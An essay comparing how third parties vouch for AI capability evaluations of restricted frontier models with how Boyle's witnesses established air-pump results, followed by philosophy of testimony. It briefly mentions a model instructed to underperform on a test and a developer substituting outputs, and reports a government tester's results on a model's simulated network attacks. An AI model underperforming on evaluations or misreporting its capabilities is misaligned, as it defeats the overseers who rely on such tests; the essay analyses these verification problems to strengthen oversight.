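# Vouching for experimental results one did not produce, from Boyle's witnesses to auditors of restricted AI models

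## What does it mean to vouch for a result one did not produce?

To vouch for an experimental result one did not produce is to tell other people that they can rely on it. Scientists often do this. Hardly anyone who accepts a measurement from a particle collider or the result of a ten-year drug trial could repeat the work. Robert Boyle faced the same problem around 1660, when few of his contemporaries could afford to build an air-pump like his. It has recently taken a new form at AI companies, which test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, often while nobody outside the company can use those models, and then publish a score.

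The producer is the person or organisation that ran the experiment and reports its result. The relying reader, who may be a regulator, an insurer, a hospital or another scientist, has to decide whether to act on that result and cannot check it first-hand. The voucher did not produce the result but tells the reader that it is safe to rely on.

Vouching gives the reader a reason to trust an existing result, whereas replication means running the experiment again independently, which produces a second result to compare with the first. Someone can vouch accurately for every detail of a run that came out as it did by luck, and a replicator can get a different answer even when the original producer reported honestly. People in AI use the words more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among the AI developers that belong to this industry body,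 counts re-running a developer's tests as "confirmation", together with reviews that re-run nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, draws a more useful distinction between verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which means measuring or characterising a system. In these terms, vouching is verification, and anyone who goes on to measure the system becomes the producer of a new result.

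It also matters which claim the voucher is supporting. "The result is sound" can mean that the run happened as the producer reported it, with the stated apparatus, number of trials and count, and nothing left out. It can mean that the test measures what the producer says it measures. In one of the Frontier Model Forum's examples, a quiz on pathogens may measure the ability to create a biological weapon or may merely reflect general knowledge of microbiology, and honest record-keeping can't settle which. The statement can also mean that the result holds beyond the test, for other users, under other conditions, or against a more determined attempt.

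### The parts of an AI test

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose performance is at or near the best yet achieved; Brundage and colleagues include models up to a year behind the state of the art. Most are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and produce text in reply. An evaluation tests what such a model can do or tends to do. The score depends partly on the harness, which is the software, tools (such as a web browser or a way to run code) and instructions that surround the model. A model that fails a task in a bare chat window may solve it with a good harness. The score also depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to draw out the model's best performance, for instance by rewriting the instructions, allowing more computing time or letting the model try again after a failure. An outsider who sees only a low score can't tell whether the model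 is weak or the test was half-hearted.

The version of a model that reaches the public may also not be the one that produced the score. Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) point out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that tests before release typically use these development checkpoints.

A reader who had the model could avoid all this by rerunning the test. This is possible with an open model, because the developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that define the model, and anyone with enough computing power can load them. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and outsiders can use it only through a chat product or a programming interface. Most readers can't use a restricted model even in those ways, because the developer keeps it internal or opens it only to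 selected users. Brundage and colleagues expect information from inside the companies to matter more over time, partly because developers might deploy certain dangerous systems only internally.

Waiting for a public release does not solve the problem either. The public version usually has safeguards, and if it refuses a hazardous task, the tester does not learn whether it could have done the task. Testers therefore want a version with minimal safeguards, which developers have good reason not to release publicly. Some developers also withhold details of the chemical and biological threats they test for, to prevent misuse.

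### Thirty tasks out of a hundred

Suppose a company tests an unreleased model on 100 hazardous tasks and reports that the model solved 30. The company's own limit is 50, so the model passes by that rule. Outside readers don't have the model, the tasks, or the transcripts. What someone vouching for the result could add depends on what they do.

The weakest way to vouch for a result is to relay the report. A newspaper that prints "30 of 100" and names the company establishes that the company reported that figure, which helps if the company later changes its story, but it doesn't catch errors in the test.

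Reviewing the method takes more work. The reviewer reads the design of the evaluation (the tasks or a sample of them, the scoring rules, the harness, the statistics) and judges whether a score of 50 would mean what the company takes it to mean. The reviewer might find that 40 of the 100 tasks are textbook questions, or that the harness allowed one short attempt at problems that a human expert would work on for days. Either finding would change what the 30 measures. But the reviewer takes the number itself on trust, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that a methodology review cannot catch implementation errors or faults that emerge only when the tests run.

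By inspecting the records, the person vouching can learn more about the run itself. Suppose the company opens its logs, and the inspector finds that the software crashed on 12 tasks, which the company counted as failures. The model then solved 30 of the 88 tasks it properly attempted, so without the crashes it could have scored anywhere from 30 to 42 and would still have passed. With 25 crashes, the range would reach 55, and nobody could say whether the model had passed. An inspector might also find an earlier run with a higher score, or that the company tested an older checkpoint than the model it means to release. The weakness is that the company made the records and chose which ones to open. The hardest part is confirming that it has left out nothing material, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem.

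A voucher who recomputes the result from the raw data, here the model's 100 answers, replaces the producer's count with a new one. A recount might give 38 instead of 30 because the company's automatic grader had rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. But a recount cannot detect a fault that arose before the model answered. If somebody loaded an old checkpoint by mistake, or told the model to underperform, every recount of those answers will still give 30.

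Watching a run deals with part of that. The person vouching sits beside the company's staff, or follows on a live connection, while the checkpoint loads, the instructions go in and the score comes out. How much this establishes depends on whether the watcher can tell that the machine is running the model the staff say it is, and that the answers come from that model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested a version of this problem. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and then trained an auditing program to detect whether a developer had reported a classifier's real response to a query or swapped in its response to a different input. Access to the classifier's internal workings was decisive, and mattered more than extra queries or a larger auditing program. Small classifiers are much simpler than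 a frontier model, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance, as a working auditor would not. Still, the result is some reason to think that a witness who sees only inputs and outputs can miss a substitution.

This ranking, from relaying up to watching, applies only to whether the run happened as the company reported it. A good methods reviewer who never enters the building can say more about whether the 100 tasks measure hazardous ability than a witness who watched every task. No voucher can say much about whether the score of 30 holds beyond the test, because there is only one run to go on. Better elicitation might raise the same model's score to 55, in which case a reader who took a voucher's accurate confirmation of the 30 to mean "this model cannot do more" would be wrong.

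To find out, someone has to test the model again. A strict replication requires a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubrics. The Frontier Model Forum says this is often difficult to achieve. Retesting can expose faults that a paper review misses, such as a score that shifts with small changes in the wording of a prompt. But a frontier model does not give the same answers every time, so a second score of 27 or 33 would not refute the original 30.

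### When the outside tester becomes a producer

Whoever reruns the test needs access that the company controls. Brundage and colleagues describe the usual problem: a company's own statements may benefit from inside access but come from a party with a stake in the answer, while outsiders may have no stake but too little access. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access to its internal systems, and government testers are two attempts to combine inside access with independence.

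The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models that developers give it before release under voluntary agreements. One of them was Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

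AISI built the simulation, ran the model and counted the successes, so the 3 of 10 is its own result, not an Anthropic result that it vouched for. This helps a good deal if a reader distrusts a company's account of its own model, since AISI does not sell the model. But the reader must now trust AISI instead, and still cannot rerun the test. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos before its release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The research group Epoch AI used public evidence to judge whether the Mythos models were a big leap in cyber capability, and for a restricted model that evidence is mostly what people with access have reported.

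AISI was frank about the limits of its result. The model had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Its performance was still improving at that limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but AISI warned against reading much into that. The model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure did not necessarily measure what the simulation was meant to test. AISI was careful to state these caveats, but readers have only its word for them, as they do for the count.

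Ten attempts is also a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% (an exact 95% confidence interval). AISI returned to the model in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* for the broadcaster ARY News, quoted the new finding that a newer checkpoint had completed the corporate-network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. Six in ten is within the range compatible with the earlier count, so the two corporate-network counts alone do not prove that the newer checkpoint is better at that task. Both checkpoints are called Mythos Preview, so anyone who vouches for "the Mythos Preview result" has to say which checkpoint they mean. A reader who found the figure in Shah's article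 relies on Shah to have quoted it accurately, on AISI to have counted correctly, and on Anthropic to have supplied the checkpoint it said it was supplying.

Outsiders can review some of AISI's method, because in June AISI announced that it was open-sourcing parts of the research software behind its evaluations. But they cannot repeat the result without the model, and even AISI can lose access to models. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported a second refusal by Anthropic and said that OpenAI might also withhold new models.

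Some of the pressure came from Washington. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, from October, cites reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until a US review. In the same article, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was now testing the latest generation of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though the announcement did not list every model. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

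## How did Boyle's witnesses establish results that few could repeat?

Around 1660 Robert Boyle set out to settle questions about the air by experiment. He was a son of the Earl of Cork and could afford the equipment. The instrument maker Ralph Greatorex and, above all, Boyle's assistant Robert Hooke built him a machine that pumped air out of a glass globe. Boyle described forty-three trials in *New Experiments Physico-Mechanicall, Touching the Spring of the Air, and its Effects* (1660), but very few of his readers would ever see such a machine. *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985) reconstructs how Boyle and his allies tried to get the results accepted as knowledge anyway.

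### A pump that always leaked

The globe of Boyle's air pump, or receiver, held about thirty quarts and had an opening at the top for a candle, a mouse or a barometer. Below it, a stopcock led to a brass cylinder about 14 inches long and 3 inches across, where a leather-topped piston moved on a geared rack. With the stopcock closed, the operator wound the piston to the top and then drew it down. When he opened the stopcock, some of the air in the globe rushed into the cylinder. He closed it again, took out a small valve and pushed the piston back up, which drove that air outside. With these dimensions, each stroke removed at best about a twentieth of the remaining air. Removing nine-tenths of the original air would take forty or fifty strokes, each harder than the last, even with perfect seals.

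The seals were imperfect. Boyle closed the top with a sticky plaster, the stopcock with pitch, resin and wood ash, and the piston with salad oil. He mended cracked glass with a paste of quicklime and cheese scrapings.

The trial Boyle prized most shows roughly how well this worked. A barometer is a tube of mercury, sealed at the top, standing in an open dish of mercury. Boyle thought the pressure of the air on the dish held the column up, at about 29 inches. If so, the column should sink when he enclosed the barometer in the receiver and pumped out the air. After a quarter of an hour it had sunk to about an inch above the dish and would go no lower. Boyle attributed the last inch to leakage. By that measure he had removed about 97 per cent of the air's pressure, which was very good for 1660, but the remaining inch left the result open to dispute.

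Shapin and Schaffer (1985), in *Seeing and Believing*, their chapter on Boyle's methods, call the air pump seventeenth-century "Big Science". The Dutch natural philosopher Christiaan Huygens began building one with his brother Constantijn, who pulled out for fear of the cost. In 1667 Hooke proposed a cheaper device, a wooden chamber big enough to hold a man, at an estimated £5, but it leaked. Counting generously, Shapin and Schaffer traced seven or eight pumps of Boyle's general kind in the 1660s: two or three that Boyle owned or gave away, one in The Hague, two in Paris, and less certain ones in Cambridge and Halifax. Several were out of order for months at a time.

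Nobody is known to have built an air pump from Boyle's book alone. Huygens had watched Boyle's pump at work in London in April 1661 before he started his own that autumn, and one of the Paris pumps depended on his help. Otto von Guericke in Germany, whose earlier machine Boyle had set out to improve on, had Boyle's full description but built nothing from it. Neither did the Accademia del Cimento in Florence. They may not have tried, since Guericke already had a pump and the price may have put the Florentines off. But Boyle complained in 1669 that in five or six years he had heard of only one or two engines fit to work, and he blamed the difficulty of keeping air out. That depended on details that are hard to convey in writing, such as how snugly the leather fitted and how true the cylinder was. Even Huygens, who had the book and had seen the original, abandoned his first cylinder.

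### How to multiply witnesses

Boyle wanted agreement on what he called matters of fact, such as the fall of the mercury. He was more tentative about causes. He thought anyone could read the hour from a clock's hands without knowing which of several possible mechanisms drove them. But an experience did not count as a matter of fact until other people had witnessed it, and Boyle had three ways of bringing that about.

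Boyle could have people watch his experiments in person. The Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, had the pump brought to its ordinary meetings, and Hooke's rules for its register called for some of those present to sign the record of each experiment. Boyle named the mathematicians John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren as witnesses to the barometer trial. He justified the practice by analogy with the criminal courts, where one witness was not enough to convict a man of murder but two equally credible witnesses ordinarily were. Thomas Sprat, who wrote the Society's history, asked why people who accepted two or three witnesses in matters of life and property should refuse sixty or a hundred in matters of knowledge.

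The analogy holds only for some errors. A second witness guards against the first one lying, misreading the scale or misremembering, as long as the two don't copy each other. Extra witnesses add little protection against a fault in the apparatus, such as a leaky pump, because they all observe the same apparatus.

Boyle tried to make it possible for others to run his trials again on other machines. He wrote so that his nephew could repeat the experiments "without mistake, and with as little trouble as possible", but such repetition was rare. By the mid-1670s Boyle had heard of very few experiments made on any such machine, and he doubted that anybody, himself included, would ever re-examine many of his own.

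Most readers would neither attend a trial nor repeat one, so Boyle gave them enough detail to imagine being there. Shapin, in *Pump and Circumstance* (1984), named this "virtual witnessing" and held that it enlarges the public that can vouch for a trial. Boyle's engraving shows one particular pump, with shadows and cut-away parts, although a diagram of the principle would have been cheaper. His sentences are long because he tried to fit all the circumstances of a trial into them. Shapin and Schaffer quote his hope that the narratives would serve as "standing records", clear enough that readers could reason from a trial without repeating it.

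Boyle also reported experiments that failed. Two smooth marble discs stick when pressed together. Boyle supposed that air pressure held them, so he expected them to separate in a vacuum. He wetted two discs with alcohol to make them hold, hung a four-ounce weight from the lower one, lowered them into the receiver and pumped out the air, but they stayed together. He explained that enough air had leaked in to hold them.

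A reader could take this as a sign of honesty, since a man who hides nothing inconvenient is easier to believe about the rest. But Boyle had already used the same leak to explain the last inch of mercury, and he now used it to defend his theory against an experiment that seemed to contradict it. A vivid report can also be false. Detail helps mainly by giving anyone with a pump specific claims to contradict.

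### Water that would not fall

In December 1661 Huygens had such a pump, which he believed was better than Boyle's. He tested it with a barometer filled with water. Ordinary air pressure can hold up about 34 feet of water, so a tube of a few feet stays full until the pump has removed most of the air around it. After five or six strokes the water in Huygens's tube sank to the level of the basin, as it should. When he let the air back in, the water rose again but left a bubble about the size of a hemp seed at the top.

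Huygens wanted to know what was in that bubble, because it might mean that his pump leaked. He left some water in the evacuated receiver for many hours until its air had escaped, then filled the tube with this purged water and pumped again. The column did not fall, an effect historians call anomalous suspension. When he let a small bubble into the tube, the bubble swelled at each stroke and drove the water down. Huygens repeated the experiment many times. He decided that the weight and springiness of ordinary air could not explain the suspension, and proposed that it was caused by a subtler fluid that only a good pump would reveal.

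Huygens wrote to Sir Robert Moray of the Royal Society, who passed the news to Boyle. Boyle replied in March 1662 that Huygens had probably not pumped out enough air. Any air left in the receiver would hold the water up. So Boyle took the motionless column as a sign that the pump was poor, though Huygens had taken it as proof that the pump was excellent.

Shapin and Schaffer call this problem the "experimenters' regress", a term from the sociologist Harry Collins. Experimenters need a good pump to know whether the effect is real, but they judge whether a pump is good by whether it produces the right effect. The obvious solution is to judge the pump by something other than the disputed result, and Boyle and Huygens both tried this. Boyle recommended putting a gauge inside the receiver, either a small bladder that swells as the pressure drops or a bent tube with a trapped bubble. Huygens answered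 that he had used bladders, and had also compared purged with ordinary water. The comparison was a good test because air left in the receiver should hold up both columns, unless air escaping from the ordinary water pushed that column down. Boyle was not persuaded, and he and Hooke replied that they did not question Huygens's reasoning, "but only the stanchness of his pump".

No pump in England produced the effect for a year and a half. Huygens built a second machine and produced it again. In London the Society ordered Hooke to try, but most of the record from the spring of 1663 concerns an engine that "was not tight". Moray wondered whether London water was different from Dutch. In June Huygens came to London. A first attempt with him on 1 July failed, although he granted that the pump was tight. About a week later Hooke succeeded. Within days the physician Henry Power and others also got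 the water to stay up, after two days of drawing the bubbles out of it. In August Huygens saw it succeed two or three more times before Boyle, the Society's president Lord Brouncker and many others.

Shapin and Schaffer credit Huygens's presence, and he surely knew tricks his letters had left out. But Hooke had taken charge of the London pump in November 1662 and rebuilt it within six months, so it is hard to say whether Huygens's visit or the rebuilt pump was responsible.

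After August nobody in this circle denied that the water stayed up, but they still disagreed about why. Boyle objected that, without a gauge, they couldn't rule out that the receiver held enough air to support 3 or 4 feet of water, which would take roughly a tenth of ordinary air pressure. Huygens recorded a pipe 7 feet high, which, if full, would need about a fifth of ordinary pressure. Boyle's first pump had got down to about a thirtieth, so a leak was starting to look like a weak explanation.

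Boyle then tried a better test, without the pump. Ordinary air holds up about 30 inches of mercury, so he and his assistant spent at least four days removing air from mercury and then stood it in a long tube in the open. That autumn both he and Brouncker reported columns of at least 52 inches. No leak could explain the extra 22 inches, because there was no vacuum for air to leak into. Boyle conceded that his theory of the air was insufficient, though not false, and Brouncker supposed that some other fluid held up the excess. A modern explanation would involve the attraction between liquid and glass, surface tension, viscosity and perhaps some residual air. Boyle never published an account of the effect.

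### Hobbes at the door

Thomas Hobbes, the political philosopher, had attacked the enterprise in August 1661 in his *Dialogus physicus*, a conversation between himself and a defender of the experimenters. He asks why only about fifty men meet at Gresham College, the Society's home, and whether anyone may come and give an opinion. The defender says no and admits that the place is not public. Hobbes replies that, in that case, its master could turn the fifty into a hundred if he pleased.

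Hobbes was right that the Society restricted admission. It had announced a limit of fifty-five members, not counting barons and above, and although it relaxed the limit in 1661, it continued to choose whom to admit. Boyle's printed reports described the experiments to people who could not get in, but Hobbes had a further objection. Unless everyone sees a phenomenon together, he said, those who were absent have only testimony, as they do when they read a history. Boyle could accept this, because his comparison with murder trials presupposes that experimenters depend on testimony and can judge it well or badly.

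Selecting witnesses does the most damage when only those who will agree are admitted. The Society did not do that on the question that mattered most to Hobbes, whether a true vacuum can exist. Power, who helped to confirm Huygens's effect, was a declared plenist, someone who holds that all space is full of matter. Hobbes was a plenist too, but on Shapin and Schaffer's reading, the Society kept him out because he refused to accept experiment as the way to settle things. Huygens dined with Hobbes in London in that same summer of 1663, when the water that did not fall was giving plenists some comfort, but no evidence survives that anyone mentioned the effect.

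Hobbes also said that the pump leaked. He argued that air slipped between the leather and the brass, and that the cylinder itself stretched when the force was great enough. He attributed the deaths of animals in the receiver to a violent wind rather than a lack of air. Boyle replied that his pump now stood under water, which kept common air out. Shapin and Schaffer think it very likely that Hobbes prompted this redesign, although the Society had been urging Boyle to get on with an "intended alteration" five months before the *Dialogus* appeared. In 1669 Boyle admitted that air could still creep into the new machine, so Hobbes was right about ordinary leaks.

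Hobbes's larger claim was that part of the air is so fine that no seal could stop it, so the receiver was always full. He was attacking a claim Boyle had not made. By "vacuum" Boyle meant a space almost empty of air, and he allowed that some ethereal matter might remain. Wallis complained that Hobbes refuted people by changing the meanings of their words. If you spoke of chalk, Wallis said, Hobbes would tell you that by chalk he meant cheese.

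Hobbes and Boyle disagreed most deeply about causes. Hobbes held that philosophy was the knowledge of how causes produce effects, so a collection of agreed facts was not philosophy. He also argued that if one could reason from effects to causes at all, a single experiment should be enough. Boyle answered that he aimed to show that the air has a spring, meaning that it pushes back when compressed, not to explain what causes it. This distinction is hard to maintain, because the spring was itself Boyle's explanation of why the mercury stood where it did. Shapin and Schaffer find no stated rule by which he moved from treating it as a hypothesis to treating it as a fact.

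Huygens's water partly supports Hobbes, because everyone came to agree on what happened, but their agreement did not explain why it happened. It does not support his contempt for repeated trials, because Boyle found out that his theory was incomplete because people kept experimenting. Hobbes could explain any result with the same two assumptions, a perfectly fluid air and earthy particles moving about in it, so no result could have shown him that he was wrong.

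### Gentlemen, servants and jurors

Shapin argued in *A Social History of Truth* (1994) that readers trusted Boyle's word because he was a gentleman. Genteel society assumed that a man with an independent income had no need to lie, but that servants and tradesmen might, because they depended on other people's favour. Calling a gentleman a liar could lead to a duel. On Shapin's account, experimenters adopted this code, which let them dispute a report without accusing its author of lying. They blamed Huygens's pump for eighteen months and never questioned his honesty, which is consistent with Shapin's argument.

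The same book draws attention to Boyle's technicians, few of whom he names in his own books. He often mentions workmen to complain about them. Yet the pump trials suggest that the operator's skill mattered a great deal. Between 1661 and 1663, by Shapin and Schaffer's account, only Hooke could make the London machine work well, and Boyle never got the water to stay up in his own pumps at Oxford. When the water first stayed up in London, Boyle was at his sister's house in Essex and learned of it from a letter by Hooke. For the moment he was relying on the word of a man he had employed. Readers who trusted Boyle were often relying, in turn, on his judgement of the people who had worked the pump and read the scale.

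Other historians think that Shapin made too much of rank. Barbara Shapiro, in *A Culture of Fact* (2000), traced "matter of fact" to the English courts, where juries decided what had been done and judges decided questions of law. Most jurors were not gentlemen. Social standing was one of several things they were supposed to weigh, along with how many witnesses there were, whether each had been in a position to see, what he knew of the subject, and whether he stood to gain. Shapiro argued that historians, travel writers and then natural philosophers borrowed this way of handling testimony from the law.

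Boyle's own words give her a good deal of support. He argued from murder trials, and he required a witness to know the matter and report it faithfully, without mentioning birth. When he called on Wallis to vouch for another important experiment, he recommended him as "a very competent judge in these matters". Rank may have counted for more with readers who didn't know who Wallis was and knew only that the author was an earl's son.

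## Can a reader know a result on the word of someone who did not produce it?

A reader in 1660 who had never met John Wallis had only Boyle's word that Wallis was a competent judge, and usually only Boyle's word that he had been present at the experiment. Philosophers call such evidence testimony, which covers anything people believe because someone else said or wrote it. Since the eighteenth century they have argued about what entitles anyone to believe it.

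### Hume, Reid and the burden of proof

David Hume gave the stricter answer in *Of Miracles* (1748). Nothing in a report guarantees that it is true, so he thought people learn to believe witnesses as they learn what weather to expect in June, by finding that reports and facts usually agree. Experience also teaches them to believe witnesses less when the witnesses contradict each other, are few, stand to gain, or hesitate or insist too strongly. A strange report needs better witnesses than an ordinary one. Hume thought that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost had reasoned correctly. But the prince was wrong about frost, and a new apparatus often produces results just as far outside readers' experience.

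Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), held that nature gives people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency, which he called the principle of credulity, to believe what others tell them. He argued that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in small children and grow as they learn, but small children believe almost anything and experience makes them more careful. On this view, a listener may believe a speaker unless the listener has a reason to doubt. Reid's point about children explains where trust comes from better than it justifies trust, since a natural habit can still be a bad one.

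C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), raised a different objection to Hume's theory. Hume bases belief in witnesses on "our observation" that they are usually right, but "our" could mean the listener's or mankind's in general. If it means the listener's, there is far too little observation, because most people have never checked the geography of distant countries or the circulation of the blood for themselves. If it means mankind's, the listener knows of it only through other people's reports, so Hume's argument relies on the kind of testimony it is supposed to justify.

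Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, tentatively suggested a way to defend Hume. A child who hears an adult talk about the cat can usually see both the cat and the adult looking at it. Many such episodes could teach the child that people mostly talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman did not press the point, and it is hard to extend from a cat the child can see to a particle that no listener will ever see.

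Hume's and Reid's theories differ less than they seem to when applied to experimental results. Goldman imagines a driver in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone describes the make and colour of each passing car. The driver can reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Under both theories, he should then stop believing them. Likewise, someone who reads a company's test of its own product already has a reason for doubt, so even under Reid's theory the reader needs to find out more about the company.

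### Ninety-nine authors

Hume's ideal witness had seen the event himself. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, described a result that no single person had seen in that sense. A 1983 physics paper with 99 authors reported it, from an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and that some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 events and isolated 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

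Hardwig thought that a reader has good reason to believe such a result if she has good reason to believe that somebody else has good reason to believe it. He was less sure whether she can know it, and left two possibilities open. Perhaps an individual can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it. Or perhaps only the group knows it, in which case neither a reader nor any of the 99 authors could truthfully say "I know this".

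He also claimed that the reader's reasons are not evidence for the result, because learning that an expert has evidence does not strengthen the case for it. This seems too strict. A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature even for someone who does not know how thermometers work, and a reliable expert's word can likewise be evidence for a reader. But Hardwig was right that the reader's reasons do not add independent support for the result, because they depend on the expert's evidence.

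In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that this dependence requires colleagues to be honest, competent and careful, and to be realistic about the limits of what they know. A physicist often lacks the time or training to check for these qualities by going through a colleague's work. Hardwig concluded that much scientific knowledge rests on the character of scientists as well as on evidence.

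Michael Blais had already objected, in *Epistemic Tit for Tat* (1987), that self-interest can keep researchers honest. They deal with one another repeatedly, and anyone caught cheating loses the cooperation of the rest, so even people of poor character have a reason to be honest. Hume had allowed for the same motive when he asked for witnesses with a reputation to lose, testifying to events so public that a lie was bound to come out. Hardwig replied that institutions can reduce the need for good character but can't remove it, because people have to run them.

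The threat of detection works where people check. Hardwig allowed in 1985 that experts will discover a colleague's bias. But he observed that scientists don't repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it "seems fishy", and a competent fraud will try to avoid raising suspicion. If only a few people can access the data, only they can detect problems, and the reader depends on their honesty.

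Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, rejects a different part of Hardwig's view, the claim that scientists need to trust each other. He defines trusting a colleague as acting on the assumption that she has good reasons for what she reports. Relying on her means assuming only that she can report on the basis of good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitter in this sense, although even the best hitters fail more often than they succeed. A lost hiker relies on a stranger in the same way when he follows directions the stranger isn't sure of, then asks the next person he meets. Machery also cites a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a young colleague's original data after exciting early results, and later discovered that he had made the data up. Machery advises her to keep working with other people, but to judge them by real signs of competence and good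 intentions.

This advice is sensible for a laboratory, where there is usually someone else to ask, but less helpful to a regulator with a single report on a restricted model. Relying on the report in Machery's sense lets the regulator conclude only that "this might be true", and there may be nobody else to consult. Signs that somebody is trying to be accurate are also partly signs of character, so Hardwig's requirement still applies to some extent.

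### Passing on more than one knows

Hardwig's account allows for a voucher. A patient who can't judge cardiologists asks other doctors which one is good, and so has reason to believe that the doctors have reason to believe the cardiologist. He still depends on experts, and now on more of them. Hardwig insists that the chain must end with someone who has the evidence. It is less clear what the people in the middle need.

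One traditional answer is that a reader can know a result this way only if everyone who passes it on knows it too. On this view, testimony works like a line of people passing buckets of water, in which nobody can hand on a full bucket without first having one. Jennifer Lackey argued against this in *Learning from Words* (2008). She imagines a schoolteacher who believes for religious reasons that evolution is false, but who thinks she has a duty to teach what the scientific evidence best supports. The teacher tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey argues that the children come to know this, although the teacher doesn't know it because she doesn't believe it.

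A defender of the bucket line can reply that biologists know it, and that the knowledge reaches the children through the teacher. Lackey has another case in which the speaker has no earlier source who could supply the knowledge. A woman has good eyesight but also has strong, misleading reasons to think it is faulty. She ought to doubt what she sees but believes it anyway, and when she sees a badger she tells a friend, who has never heard about the supposed fault. The friend seems to learn that there is a badger, although the woman's reasons for doubt seem to prevent her from knowing it herself. One could say that she does know, or that her friend does not, but neither is easy to accept. Lackey concludes that a speaker's words have to be reliable, whatever the speaker believes, and that the listener needs some positive reason to accept them.

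So someone who vouches for a result can pass on knowledge of it without first-hand evidence, and even without believing it. For example, a press officer at the company whose model solved 30 of 100 hazardous tasks can let readers know the score even if he privately doubts the testing team, as long as the score is right and he reliably passes on what the team found. But he gives readers no more reason to believe the score than the team did, so a reader who hears it from both still has only one independent source.

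Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, because they would have agreed with him just as readily if he had been wrong. A second opinion adds support only if the person giving it was less likely to agree with a false claim than with a true one. That could be because she ran her own experiment, or because she listened to the first expert's reasons, thought of objections he had missed, and found that they failed. A methods reviewer who never touches the model can therefore add support to the company's word, but only about faults that she could have found and would have reported. A reviewer who would sign anything the company sent her adds nothing, however well qualified she is.

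### Choosing whom to believe when the evidence is secret

A reader usually can't watch the reviewer at work, so she has to judge from outside whether the review was real. Goldman's paper is about a closely related problem, how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she can't settle the question herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Suppose the expert is an auditor who has read the company's logs under a confidentiality agreement and announces that the result of 30 out of 100 is sound. Often no other expert has seen the same logs, so the reader must decide whether to believe the auditor, rather than which of two experts to believe.

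Secrecy most weakens the evidence a reader can get from experts' arguments. A novice can seldom tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but Goldman thinks she can notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not. He treats this as a fallible sign of greater expertise, and a quick, confident manner as a much weaker one, since good coaching can produce it. Critics cannot raise specific objections to a log they have never seen, so an auditor may seem to have answered every objection only because nobody else knew enough to object. They can still challenge whatever is public, such as the scoring rules or a sample of the tasks, and the auditor's replies to those challenges give the reader some evidence of expertise.

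Agreement among experts can mislead even when everything is open. Goldman points out that a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it uncritically, and that creationists would not deserve more belief than evolutionary scientists just by outnumbering them. If three auditors read the same logs, their agreement is worth something, because one may notice a crashed run that the others overlooked. But they all rely on one source, as Boyle's witnesses around one pump did, and would all miss a run that the company left out of the logs. Their agreement would count for more if one had read the logs and another had watched a fresh run.

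Secrecy does little to weaken credentials as evidence, because a professional body can assess an auditor without seeing the company's logs. But credentials can mislead even without secrecy. Goldman assumes that certifiers approve people who share their methods and accept what they take to be the basic facts, so a field with poor methods will certify people who use them. He cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession had plenty of credentials but much less real expertise. A credential is also evidence only of what the auditor is able to check, not of what the company let her see.

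A novice can judge the auditor's interests more easily than her technical reasoning. Anyone can understand who pays her and who can end her contract. Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research in which company-funded reports seldom reached unfavourable conclusions. Safety may be a good reason to hide the hazardous tasks, but not the auditor's fee, so a reader can reasonably hold it against her if she keeps the fee secret. A bias shared by everyone in the field is harder to spot, and an auditor with no stake in the result may still be bad at the job.

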